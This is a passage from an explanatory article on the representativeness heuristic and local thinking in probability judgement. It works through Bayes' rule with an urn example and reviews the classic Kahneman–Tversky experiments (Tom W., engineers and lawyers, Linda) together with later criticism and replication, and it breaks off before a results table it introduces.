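# The representativeness heuristic and local thinking: how people judge probability, and which cases they leave out

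## What does a good probability judgement require?

The representativeness heuristic is a mental shortcut in which a person judges how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described it in 1972. Since 2010 the economists Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer, with several co-authors, have built mathematical models of a related idea, local thinking, in which people judge using only the few possibilities that come to mind. Both ideas belong to the study of judgement under uncertainty, in which psychologists and economists examine how people form beliefs about things they cannot know for certain, such as who will win an election or whether a defendant is guilty.

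We need a standard to say that a probability judgement is mistaken. Researchers in the field take this standard from probability theory, and one small problem shows most of the theory they use.

### The green ball

In *How People Use Statistics*, Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025) gave participants in an online experiment this problem. Urn A contains 80% green balls and 20% blue balls, and urn B contains 20% green and 80% blue. A computer selects urn A with probability 25% or urn B with probability 75%, then draws one ball from the selected urn. The ball is green. What is the probability that it came from urn A?

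A *hypothesis* is a claim whose probability is in question. The two hypotheses here are "the ball came from A" and "the ball came from B", and exactly one is true. The *evidence* is the colour of the ball. The *base rate* of a hypothesis, which statisticians also call the prior probability, is its probability before anyone considers the evidence, so 25% for A and 75% for B. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true, which is 80% for A and 20% for B.

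In ordinary English, "likelihood" and "probability" mean the same thing, but in statistics they differ. The 80% is a likelihood, which is how often the ball is green when the urn is A, but the problem is to find the probability that the urn is A when the ball is green.

The easiest way to get from one to the other is to count. Suppose the computer runs the procedure 100 times and the results come out exactly in proportion. It selects urn A 25 times, and 20 of those draws (80%) give a green ball. It selects urn B 75 times, and 15 of those draws (20%) give a green ball.

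| | Green | Blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urn A | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Urn B | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The ball is green, so we can rule out the 65 blue draws. Of the remaining 35 draws, 20 came from urn A. The probability that the ball came from urn A is therefore 20 out of 35, or about 0.57.

Bayes' rule, which bears the name of the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes, does the same thing with probabilities in place of counts. Multiply the base rate of each hypothesis by its likelihood. This gives the probability that the hypothesis is true *and* the evidence turns up: 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 for "A and green", and 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15 for "B and green". Then divide the product for the hypothesis in question by the sum of the products for all of them:

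P(A given green) = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.15) = 0.20 / 0.35 ≈ 0.57

The same calculation can be done in odds, which makes the mental arithmetic easier. Before the draw, the odds are 3 to 1 against urn A. A green ball is four times as probable from A as from B (80% against 20%). Multiplying the two gives odds of 4 to 3 in favour of A, which is a probability of 0.57, as before. The odds form shows that the strength of evidence depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods, not on either one alone.

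So the green ball more than doubles the probability of urn A, from 0.25 to 0.57, but urn B still has a probability of 0.43. Someone who raises urn A's probability only to, say, 0.40 has *underreacted* to the evidence, and someone who raises it to 0.80 has *overreacted*.

### Cases that are not in view

The 0.15 in the calculation comes from urn B, although the question was about urn A. A person who thinks only about A may work out that "A and green" has probability 0.20 and give that as the answer. This is odd because 0.20 is below the base rate of 0.25, which would mean that drawing a green ball made A less probable, even though green favours A. Or the person may notice that A is 80% green and answer 0.80. Bordalo and colleagues found people who gave each of these answers.

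Neither depends on what urn B contains, although the correct answer does. With urn A unchanged, if B held only blue balls, a green ball would prove that the urn was A. If half of B's balls were green, the probability of A would be about 0.35. If B were 80% green, just like A, the draw would carry no information and the probability would stay at 0.25.

We call a case *counterfactual* if it matters to a judgement but is not in view. The green balls in urn B are one kind, *evidence under the alternative hypothesis*. Bordalo and colleagues also give the example of a hypochondriac, who takes a mild symptom as a sign of disease and does not consider that healthy people have such symptoms too. The patient needs to know how common the symptom is among healthy people as well as how well it fits the disease.

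Another kind is the *unobserved outcome*. A good judge does not always have to consider what else might have happened. In the original problem, the blue balls can be ignored once the drawn ball turns out to be green. Unobserved outcomes matter when someone chooses what to show. Suppose that an assistant draws two balls from the selected urn, returning the first before drawing the second, and shows the player a green one whenever at least one of the two is green. With urn A this happens 96% of the time (only two blues in a row, 0.2 × 0.2, prevent it), and with urn B 36% of the time. The products are now 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.24 and 0.75 × 0.36 = 0.27, so the probability of A is 0.24/0.51, or about 0.47. The player still sees one green ball, but urn B is now more likely because the assistant may have held back a blue one.

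The last kind is *what would have happened otherwise*, and it comes up whenever people judge causes. In *Judgment under uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) describe experienced flight instructors who noticed that a trainee's next landing was typically worse after they praised an exceptionally smooth one, and usually better after they harshly criticised a rough one. The instructors concluded that praise does harm and criticism does good.

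The instructors' observations were sound, but their conclusion did not follow from them. A landing depends partly on skill and partly on luck, and an exceptionally smooth one usually involves good luck. The next landing will therefore be more ordinary on average, whether or not the instructor says anything. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean. To find out what praise does, the instructors would have needed to compare landings that followed praise with landings that followed equally smooth ones nobody had praised. They had no landings of the second kind, and they seem not to have noticed that these were missing.

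Researchers have no single name for these cases. Enke's (2024) review of how people simplify hard problems, *The Cognitive Turn in Behavioral Economics*, describes several relevant lines of work under separate labels. *Selection neglect* is failing to allow for how information was filtered. *System neglect* is the broader tendency to focus on visible data and overlook the process that produced them. *Failures of contingent reasoning* are difficulties thinking through events that have not happened. Bordalo and colleagues connect neglect of the alternative hypothesis with confirmation bias, the tendency to read data as too favourable to a hypothesis one already has in mind.

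The separate labels have some merit. The urn, the assistant and the flight instructors are logically alike, because in each case the right answer depends on a quantity that the person does not have in front of them. But people may still go wrong for a different reason in each, so an experiment on one is at best indirect evidence about the others.

### Two rules that need no known answer

Unlike the urn problem, most questions that people care about don't have a correct answer that we can check. Nobody can calculate the true probability that a particular defendant is guilty, so nobody can say that a juror's estimate of 70% should have been 57%. Researchers can still detect some errors in such cases, because a person's probabilities have to be consistent with one another. They rely mainly on two rules to do this.

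The *conjunction rule* is that "X and Y" cannot be more probable than X alone, or than Y alone. In the table above, every draw that counts as "A and green" also counts as "A" and as "green", so the number of "A and green" draws (20) cannot exceed the number from urn A (25) or the number of green draws (35). This would hold whatever the numbers in the table were. Adding a detail to a description can therefore lower its probability or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it, however well the detail suits the rest.

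The *addition rule* is that the probability of a whole is the sum of the probabilities of its parts, provided that the parts don't overlap and leave nothing out. A green ball comes either from A or from B, so its probability is 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35. Likewise, if three teams from one country enter a tournament, the country's chance of winning must equal the sum of the three teams' chances. A person who gives the country 30% and the teams 15% each has made a mistake, and one can see this without knowing anything about the sport. The psychologist Ward Edwards made the rule part of the definition of a probability. In his *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968, online edition 2013), a probability is a number for how strongly "a somewhat idealized person" believes a statement, and the person counts as idealized because the numbers obey this rule.

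A judgement can pass these tests and still be badly wrong. Someone who sees the green ball and answers 0.10 for urn A and 0.90 for urn B, for example, satisfies the addition rule. The rules detect only beliefs that contradict one another, so detecting consistent beliefs that ignore the evidence also requires Bayes' rule, the base rates, and the likelihood of the evidence under every hypothesis being considered.

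### Shortcuts, and what psychologists believed before 1970

Outside a laboratory people rarely have those numbers, but they still form beliefs. A *heuristic* is a simple rule that stands in for a harder calculation. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of eyesight, where people judge how far away an object is partly by how sharply they see it. This rule has some merit because distant objects do look less sharp, but it leads people to overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them in very clear air. Tversky and Kahneman say that heuristics for probability are likewise "quite useful" in general but sometimes produce severe errors. Because the errors run in a predictable direction, a researcher can use them to work out which shortcut a person has taken.

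Before 1970, the prevailing view of human judgement was more favourable. *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality* (Lejarraga and Hertwig, 2021) recounts that a 1967 review of more than 160 experiments described the mind as an "intuitive statistician", whose inferences probability theory could account for reasonably well. Edwards, whose group at the University of Michigan ran many of the experiments, found that people consistently departed from the theory by changing their minds in the right direction but not by enough, which psychologists call *conservatism*.

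The typical experiment was a longer version of the urn problem. Participants imagined two bookbags of 100 poker chips, one with 70 red and 30 blue, the other with the colours reversed. A coin flip chose one of the bags. The experimenter then showed 12 chips, one at a time, supposedly drawn at random from that bag, with each chip put back before the next draw. After each chip, participants revised their estimate of the probability that the bag was the mostly red one. At the end they learned which bag it had been, and a new round began.

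Suppose that 8 of the 12 chips are red and 4 are blue. Each blue chip cancels a red one, which leaves four red chips to count. Each of these multiplies the odds by 70/30, which gives odds of about 30 to 1, or a probability of 0.97. Edwards's rule of thumb was that people needed two to five observations to change their opinion as much as one observation should. The four red chips would then count as only about one or two, and a participant who had all the information and was trying to get it right would answer somewhere between 0.66 and 0.84, well below 0.97.

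Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, varied the conditions over three experiments. The degree of conservatism did not depend on the base rates or change as the data accumulated, but it was lower when each chip carried less information. Participants learned more when their payment depended on their answers. Edwards proposed that people understand well enough what each chip means but fail to combine the evidence from the chips.

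In the early 1970s Kahneman and Tversky reported what looks like the opposite of conservatism: *base-rate neglect*, in which people give the base rate too little weight, or none, once they have evidence about the single case. Researchers have replicated both errors many times, according to the literature summary in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*. Lejarraga and Hertwig attribute part of the conflict to method. Edwards's participants saw chips one at a time and revised their estimates as they went, whereas Kahneman and Tversky's read a short description and gave a single answer. This difference may well explain part of the conflict, but Bordalo and colleagues found that two written problems with identical numbers can push people's judgements in opposite directions.

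Neither a fixed tendency to react too little nor a fixed tendency to react too much can explain this. Local-thinking models are based instead on the idea that the error may depend on which cases a person has in mind and which are missing. This raises the questions of when people leave out the alternative hypothesis, the outcome they did not observe, or the comparison they needed, and whether representativeness causes them to do so.

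## What did Kahneman and Tversky mean by representativeness?

Kahneman and Tversky first applied the idea to samples, such as 12 chips drawn from a bookbag. In *Subjective probability* (1982), a reprint of their 1972 article, they proposed that people judge how probable a sample is by whether it is "similar in essential properties to its parent population" (the group it comes from) and whether it "reflects the salient features of the process by which it is generated". A sample seems probable if it does well on both and improbable if it does badly on either.

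In the best-known test, participants read that a survey of all six-child families in a city had found 72 with the exact birth order GBGBBG (girl, boy, girl, boy, boy, girl). They estimated how many families had the order BGBBBB. If boys and girls are equally likely and births are independent, every exact order of six has the same probability, 1/64, so the best estimate is 72. Leong, Müller-Trede and McKenzie (2022) recount in *Is it a judgment of representativeness?* that 75 of the 92 participants gave a lower number.

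Five boys and one girl do not look like a population in which about half the children are girls, so BGBBBB fails on similarity. A variant of the problem isolates the other half of the definition. BBBGGG and GBBGBG both have three boys and three girls, but participants judged BBBGGG less common, presumably because a block of boys followed by a block of girls does not look like the work of chance. (Leong and colleagues dispute this explanation, since the majority answer flips when the question gives the figure for BGBBBB and asks about GBGBBG.)

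Every exact birth order is equally likely. Families with three boys and three girls are still more common than families with five boys and one girl, because 20 of the 64 possible orders have three of each and only six have a single girl. The intuition would therefore be correct if the question had asked about the number of boys and girls instead of their exact order.

Tversky and Kahneman gave the same analysis of coin flips in 1974. People think the series HTHTTH is more likely than HHHTTT, which looks too orderly, and more likely than HHHHTH, which has too many heads. The second judgement is an example of the *gambler's fallacy*, in which people judge a balanced series of fair coin flips more probable than a specific unbalanced one. A roulette player who believes that black is due after a long run of red makes the same mistake about the next spin. Tversky and Kahneman point out that later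 flips dilute a deviation rather than correct it. If a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row, the next 990 flips will still average 495 heads, which brings the expected share of heads in all 1,000 flips down to 50.5% without any extra tails.

### Sample size

The 1972 definition does not depend on sample size. The average height of ten men can match the population average just as well as the average height of a thousand can. In *Subjective Probability*, Kahneman and Tversky therefore expected sample size to have little or no effect on people's judgements.

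Sample size ought to have a large effect, because small samples tend to stray further from the population average. In the hospital problem, a large hospital has about 45 births a day and a small one about 15. For a year, each records the days on which more than 60% of the babies are boys. Tversky and Kahneman asked 95 undergraduates which hospital recorded more such days. Of these, 53 expected about the same number at both, 21 chose the large hospital, and 21 correctly chose the small one.

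The small hospital is the right answer. If each baby is a boy with probability one half, the small hospital will have about 55 such days in a year and the large one about 25. Participants did no better with heights. They gave the same probability that the average height in a random sample of men exceeds six feet whether the sample had 10, 100 or 1,000 men.

People also neglect sample size when they weigh evidence. Suppose two-thirds of the balls in an urn are one colour and one-third are another. One person draws five balls and gets four red and one white. Another draws 20 and gets 12 red and eight white. Most people think the five balls are better evidence that the urn is mostly red, because 80% of them are red, compared with 60% of the 20. But as with the poker chips, only the surplus of red over white matters, and here each surplus ball doubles the odds. The small sample has a surplus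 of three, which gives odds of 8 to 1, and the large one has a surplus of four, which gives 16 to 1.

Tversky and Kahneman found that even experienced research psychologists trusted results from small samples too much and overestimated how often such results would replicate.

### Base rates and weak evidence

In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) studied how people use evidence about a person, such as a personality sketch, to choose among possible outcomes, such as occupations. They claimed that people pick the outcome that best represents the evidence. If so, people would pay little attention to how common each outcome is or how reliable the evidence is.

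The most famous sketch describes a fictitious graduate student, Tom W. He is intelligent but not truly creative, likes order and tidy systems, writes in a dull and mechanical way with the odd corny pun or science-fiction idea, and has little feeling for other people. One group of 69 people, who never saw the sketch, estimated what share of American graduate students were in each of nine fields. A second group of 65 ranked the fields by how similar Tom W. was to the typical student in each. A third group, 114 graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom W. was to be studying them. The researchers also told these students that a psychologist had written the sketch during Tom W.'s last year of high school, based on projective tests, in which people respond to ambiguous material such as inkblots.

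The table gives the average estimates and ranks, with 1 for the most similar or most likely field.

| Field | Estimated share of students | Similarity rank | Likelihood rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities and education | 20% | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Social science and social work | 17% | 8.2 | 8.0 |
| Business administration | 15% | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Physical and life sciences | 12% | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Engineering | 9% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
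| Law | 9% | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Medicine | 8% | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Computer science | 7% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Library science | 3% | 4.2 | 4.7 |

The two columns of ranks are nearly the same. Judged likelihood correlated 0.97 with similarity, where 1 would be a perfect match, and −0.65 with the base rates, so the students tended to rate the more common fields as less likely. The 0.97 compares averages from separate groups, and any one person's judgements would probably agree less closely. Still, more than 95% of the psychology students thought computer science was more likely than humanities and education, even though the latter had about three times as many students.

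That would be reasonable if the sketch were strong evidence, at least three times as common among computer scientists as among students of humanities and education. But the psychology students did not trust such sketches. They gave a median estimate that predictions from projective tests would name the right field 23% of the time. Always guessing humanities and education would be right almost as often, 20% of the time by the base-rate group's estimates.

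Kahneman and Tversky (1972) report in a draft of *On the Psychology of Prediction* that they then told the students Tom W. was in fact training to teach handicapped children. They asked for a theory of how his personality had led him there. The sensible reply was that the sketch was probably wrong, but only 24% of them mentioned that possibility.

Another experiment in the 1973 paper tested whether the reliability of the evidence affects people's predictions. Participants read five short sketches of graduate students, describing them as boys in ninth grade. Kahneman and Tversky told 55 of the participants that people like them predict the right field from such sketches about 55% of the time, and told 50 others that the figure was 27%. The less reliable the evidence is, the closer a prediction should stay to the base rates. But the two groups ranked the fields in much the same way. The average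 correlation between their rankings and the base rates was 0.13 in the group told 55% and 0.16 in the group told 27%. Confidence was lower in the second group, at 0.56 compared with 0.70, but that was still about twice the success rate those participants had been given.

In the engineers and lawyers problem, Kahneman and Tversky stated the base rates explicitly. They told 85 participants that a panel of psychologists had written descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups then read the same five descriptions, supposedly picked at random, and judged the probability that each man was an engineer. One of the men, Jack, spends his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

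Nobody knows how much more common Jack's description is among engineers than among lawyers, but the experiment doesn't require that number. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, a description multiplies the odds by the same factor in both groups. The starting odds that Jack is an engineer are 30 to 70 in one group and 70 to 30 in the other, so the final odds should differ by a factor of (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.44, whatever the description. If people in the 30-to-70 group put Jack's chance of being an engineer at 50%, people in the 70-to-30 group should put it at about 84%. The actual averages over the five descriptions were 50% and 55%, a statistically significant difference but far smaller than Bayes' rule implies.

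When participants knew nothing about a man, they used the base rate and answered 30% in one group and 70% in the other. They did not use it for Dick, whose description (30, married, no children, able, motivated, well liked by his colleagues) carries no information about his profession. The median answer for Dick was 50% in both groups, which is what someone who judged only by resemblance would say, because he resembles an engineer and a lawyer equally well.

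This fits the theory, but neglecting the base rate is conceptually distinct from judging by resemblance, as the review *Representativeness and fallacies of probability judgment* notes. A person might judge by resemblance and then adjust for the base rate, or might ignore the base rate for an unrelated reason, such as not seeing that it is relevant. The review also notes that people who ignore base rates, sample size and predictability when they judge a probability do consider them when they say how confident they are, much as the participants with the 27% sketches did.

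By 1974 Tversky and Kahneman were using one heuristic, representativeness, to explain how people judge whether an object belongs to a class, whether an event came from a process, and whether a process will produce an event. They illustrated it with Steve, a shy man with a need for order, who sounds like a librarian even though there are many more farmers than librarians.

### Added details

Critics could argue that participants in these experiments doubted the stated base rates or took the sketches to be better evidence than they were. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) looked for an error that did not depend on these beliefs. They used the conjunction rule, which says that "A and B" cannot be more probable than B alone and holds whatever people believe about the base rates or the sketch. Resemblance does not follow this rule, because adding a fitting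 detail makes a description a better match. People who judge probability by resemblance should therefore sometimes break the rule, an error called the *conjunction fallacy*.

Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Is it more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement? Of 142 undergraduates, 85% chose the feminist bank teller.

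In a longer version, one group ranked eight statements about Linda by probability, and another ranked them by how closely she resembled the typical member of each class. The average probability ranks had a correlation of 0.98 with the other group's ranks. Doctoral students in decision science, who had taken several advanced courses in probability, committed the fallacy almost as often as beginners (85% against 89%). Training helped when the comparison was easier to notice. When 64 graduate students who had studied some statistics rated only the two critical statements, 36% committed the fallacy.

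When Tversky and Kahneman left out the sketch and said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule. This is probably their best evidence that the resemblance causes the error, since the two statements were the same with and without the sketch. Critics have long argued over how participants understand the phrase "bank teller", but that phrase appeared in both versions.

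Medical knowledge did not prevent this error. Tversky and Kahneman asked practising physicians to rank the probability of symptoms in cases such as a woman with a blood clot in the lung. Shortness of breath is a typical symptom of this condition, and partial paralysis is a very unusual one. On average, 91% ranked the combination of a typical and an unusual symptom as more probable than the unusual symptom alone.

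Offering money didn't prevent the error either. Participants could win $25 by picking a sequence that then turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The sequence GRGRRR is RGRRR with a green added in front, so it can never appear without RGRRR. But it has a larger share of green, which makes it look more like the die, and 65% of the 125 people who played for real money chose it.

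In other problems the added detail did not match a stereotype. In October 1980, when Björn Borg had just won his fifth Wimbledon title, 93 people ranked the probability of several outcomes if he reached the 1981 final. Of these, 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. Losing the first set and then winning fit their image of Borg better than losing the first set did.

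In the flood problem, nobody saw both statements. One group of students estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another group estimated the probability of a California earthquake that would cause such a flood. The average was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together, even though a flood can have many other causes. Professional forecasters made the same kind of error. They gave a 0.14% probability to a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and 0.47% to a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a break.

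Fewer students committed the conjunction fallacy when asked for a count instead of a percentage. When asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. Only 25% did so when asked how many of 100 men fell into each group. The fallacy depends partly on whether people picture a set of individuals, which lets them see that the second group is part of the first.

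### Typical or diagnostic?

By 1983, Tversky and Kahneman were using "representative" to mean more than "similar". They described representativeness as a correspondence between an outcome and a model, such as a person, a coin or the world economy. An outcome represents the model if it shares the model's main features or if the model tends to produce it. The second condition allows a flood to represent an earthquake, even though the two are not similar.

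*Judgments Of and By Representativeness* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) lists four relations that representativeness covers: between a value and a distribution, an instance and a category, a sample and a population, and an effect and a cause. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that people judge these relations in different ways. For example, they judge how representative an income is of college professors mainly by how common they think it is, but they judge whether a robin is a representative bird by similarity.

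An example may be representative because it is typical, like most of the others in its group, or because it captures what is special about the group. These two senses can conflict. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that New York is the prototype of an American city, but people asked for a typical one would be more likely to name Cincinnati.

In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman defined the second sense more precisely. An attribute is representative of a class if it is *diagnostic*, meaning much more common in that class than in a relevant comparison class. Of 105 participants, 65% thought that having divorced more than four times was more representative of a Hollywood actress than voting Democratic. But when they asked a different group of 102 people which actresses were more numerous, 83% chose those who vote Democratic.

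Both answers can be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 5% of Hollywood actresses and 0.5% of other women have divorced more than four times, and that 60% of the actresses and 50% of the others vote Democratic. Divorcing that often is ten times as common among actresses as among other women, while voting Democratic is only 1.2 times as common. Yet 12 times as many actresses vote Democratic as have divorced that often. The typical and the diagnostic member of a group are similar when the distinctive attribute is also common, but differ when it is rare.

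The difference between typicality and diagnosticity affects which cases a person leaves out. In the urn problem, typicality corresponds to the likelihood of drawing a green ball from urn A, which is 80%. Diagnosticity corresponds to the ratio of that likelihood to the likelihood for urn B, or 80% to 20%. A person who judges by typicality ignores urn B. A person who judges by diagnosticity considers urn B's contents, but can still go wrong by forgetting that the computer selects urn B three times as often as urn A. Gennaioli and Shleifer later built their models on the diagnostic sense of representativeness.

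### An easy question in place of a hard one

In their 1972 draft, Kahneman and Tversky wrote that "judgments of likelihood are reduced to judgments of similarity". Their 1983 paper says more about how this happens. It describes *natural assessments*, which people make constantly, without meaning to and without any task that calls for them. When we hear that Woody Allen's aunt wanted him to become a dentist, we immediately compare him with our idea of a dentist, which is why the remark is mildly funny. A person may use a natural assessment deliberately to estimate a probability, may drift towards it without intending to, or may not notice that it answers a different question.

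In 2002, Kahneman and the psychologist Shane Frederick developed this into a general account called *attribute substitution*. When a person has to judge one property of something (the target attribute) but another property (the heuristic attribute) comes to mind more easily, they judge the easier one and give the result as their answer, often without noticing the switch. With Linda, the target is the probability that she is a bank teller. Estimating it requires some idea of how many women like her become bank tellers, which few people know offhand. Instead, they use the impression they formed while reading of how well she fits their idea of a bank teller, and turn a poor fit into a low probability. Slower, deliberate thinking may catch the mistake, but only if the person sees a reason to check.

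On this account, probability ranks track similarity ranks because, for many people, the two are the same judgement. The account also explains why people neglect base rates, sample size and the reliability of the evidence, since none of these affects how similar Tom W. is to a computer scientist.

The data do not show that people completely substitute representativeness for probability, since the base rate had a small effect in the engineers and lawyers experiment. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman wrote that their early work had included an "extreme hypothesis", that some probability judgements rest on representativeness alone. They thought most of the evidence supported a more moderate view, in which representativeness strongly influences such judgements without completely controlling them.

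### What the heuristic could not predict

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, a long-standing critic of this research, complained in 1996 that its heuristics explained both too little and too much. He said that nobody had specified when or how they operate, and that one or another of them would fit almost any result after the fact. If people neglect the base rate, the error could be attributed to representativeness, and if they rely on it too heavily, as Edwards's conservative participants seemed to, it could be attributed to anchoring, in which people start from one number and adjust it too little.

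The complaint is partly unfair. Tversky and Kahneman point out that researchers can measure representativeness by asking people which of two outcomes is more representative. In the Tom W. and Linda experiments, separate groups judged representativeness, and their rankings matched the probability rankings very closely. The 1972 definition also implied that sample size would hardly affect people's judgments.

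But such measurements give an order of outcomes for only one problem at a time. They do not show which features of a new problem people will notice, what they will compare it with, or how large the error will be. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that the size of the bias depends on the problem, the design of the experiment, how much statistics the participants know, and what hints they receive. That is probably true, but it does not help predict a result.

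With the green ball, for example, the heuristic implies that people will overestimate the probability of urn A, because a green ball looks more like a draw from A than from B. But it does not imply a specific estimate or explain why some people answer 0.20, which is below the base rate. To predict answers like these, a theory has to specify in advance which possibilities come to mind and how people combine them. Gennaioli and Shleifer set out to do this in 2010.

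## Do the classic errors survive criticism and replication?

Many psychologists have doubted that the participants in these experiments were making mistakes. The Linda problem has drawn the most criticism, partly because it is the most famous and partly because it depends so heavily on a few ordinary words.

### What does "probable" mean?

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argued that people who choose the feminist bank teller are giving a sensible answer to a different question. In everyday English and German, "probable" can mean plausible, or supported by the evidence at hand. According to the philosopher Paul Grice, listeners work out which meaning a speaker intends by assuming that what they are told is relevant. If "probable" has its mathematical meaning, Linda's sketch is irrelevant, because the conjunction rule ranks the two statements without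 it. Participants therefore look for a meaning that makes the sketch relevant.

To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich and then asked them to explain the word "probability" to an imaginary participant who spoke little German. Fifteen students broke the conjunction rule. Only seven of the 39 explanations were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who broke the rule gave no mathematical explanation.

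This helps the critics less than it seems to. The most common explanation was "possibility", and the same rule applies to possibility, since Linda can be a feminist bank teller only if she can be a bank teller. "Plausible" is a better defence, because an added detail can make a story more coherent.

In another experiment, some participants first rated how good an example Linda was of each category. This gave them a use for the sketch, so they should have been freer to read "probable" mathematically. Errors fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among participants who were thinking aloud. But Kahneman and Tversky could also have predicted a fall. If people judge resemblance without noticing that they were asked about probability, a separate question about resemblance should help them notice.

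The relevance argument also explains why almost everyone obeyed the rule when Tversky and Kahneman left out the sketch. People could then read the question mathematically without ignoring anything they had been told. The difference between answers with and without the sketch is therefore weaker evidence for representativeness than it first appears.

Bets are a better test because the answer doesn't depend on what people mean by "probable". A bet on the bank teller wins whenever a bet on the feminist bank teller does, and it also wins if she is a bank teller but not a feminist. When Tversky and Kahneman asked which statement people would bet on to win $10, 56% chose the feminist bank teller. That is far fewer than the 89% who made the error in the standard version, but still a majority.

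That bet was hypothetical, but the die game paid real money and 65% still chose the longer sequence. Hertwig and Gigerenzer repeat a suggestion that these players thought they were betting on the number of greens and reds, in any order. If so, the longer sequence was the best choice, with a probability of 0.082 compared with 0.041 for the shorter one. But the players would have had to misread the instructions, which said that the chosen sequence had to appear on successive rolls.

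### Does "bank teller" mean "not a feminist"?

People may read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist" when it appears next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement". Participants who read it this way break no rule of probability by judging the feminist bank teller more likely, because the two groups no longer overlap and the feminist one could be larger.

Some people clearly do take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. When Tversky and Kahneman specified that the statement covered Linda "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", errors fell from 89% to 57%. In other researchers' studies, the effect of similar changes ranged from almost nothing to a fall from 75% to 21%. Dulany and Hilton asked 61 people which reading they had in mind. Of the 32 who seemed to make the error, only 16 had taken "bank teller" to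 include both feminists and non-feminists, so 26% of the whole group definitely broke the conjunction rule. Hertwig and Gigerenzer conclude from this literature that between 20% and 50% of participants add the unstated "not".

Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated the problem, and several of their 1983 experiments make this reading hard to sustain. They reminded the physicians that a patient could have more than one of the listed symptoms. When asked afterwards, 60 of 62 physicians said they had taken each symptom to be one among several rather than the only one. When another 24 physicians discussed their errors as a group, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers. In the Borg problem, participants checked strings of won and lost sets against each statement, and they counted matches in which Borg lost the first set but went on to win as cases of losing the first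 set.

Tversky and Kahneman also gave the two Linda statements to separate groups, so that nobody could read one in contrast to the other. People still ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable on average, at 3.3 compared with 4.4 for the bank teller, where 1 is the most probable. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply, correctly, that the word "probable" was just as ambiguous in this version.

### How many of 100 women like Linda?

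Asking for a count avoids the word "probability". In 1988 the psychologist Klaus Fiedler described Linda and asked how many of 100 people like her were bank tellers, and how many were bank tellers and active feminists. Across seven problems of this kind, 23% of answers broke the conjunction rule, compared with 73% when he asked about probability. A second experiment gave 25% and 70%. Hertwig and Gigerenzer found even lower error rates. None of the 20 students in one experiment made the error, and three of 23 did in another. One team reported almost no improvement (85% to 81%), but it is unclear whether they asked for counts or percentages.

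Tversky and Kahneman, who discovered the effect in 1983, thought that counts help people picture one group inside another. Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought that counts help because "how many" has only one meaning. They tested this by removing the cues meant to create that picture. When they described Linda alone and did not say how many women to imagine, only 16% made the error. When they kept the 200 women but asked for the probability that one of them, picked at random, was a bank teller, 67% made it. These results favour their explanation, although each group had only about 25 people. Researchers who later varied the two factors separately concluded instead that a count helps only if the problem also supplies a group to count.

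Part of the improvement comes from the type of answer requested, which is separate from both explanations. People make fewer conjunction errors when they estimate numbers than when they rank statements, and most probability versions of the problem asked for a ranking. Hertwig and Gigerenzer attribute about 30 of the roughly 70 percentage points of improvement to this difference.

In all these experiments each participant judged both groups of women, so they could compare the two. When people can't make that comparison, the error returns, even when they estimate counts. Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked people how many of the 2,000 words in four pages of a novel have seven letters and end in "ing", and how many have seven letters with "n" in sixth place. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" in sixth place. People who saw only one question gave average estimates of 425 for "ing" and 212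 for "n". Those who saw both gave average estimates of 282 and 457, and only 26% of them gave the higher estimate for "ing".

### An experiment designed by both sides

In 1996, Kahneman and Tversky reported a version of the Linda problem in which separate groups estimated the number of "bank tellers" and the number of "bank tellers and active feminists". The second estimate was higher. Hertwig objected that "and" can also join two groups into a larger one, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". In a replication in Munich, he found that the error disappeared when he wrote "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement".

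The two sides then ran experiments together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter, a method they called adversarial collaboration (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*). Hertwig proposed the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", which cannot refer to the larger group, and predicted that it would remove the error, while Kahneman predicted that it would not.

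Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description. In the first experiment, they also estimated how many were high school teachers. In the second, they saw no other description. In the third, they ranked six groups and then estimated the number of people in each, with five of the groups included only for comparison. Twenty years later, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated the second experiment with 1,032 people. The table gives the average estimates.

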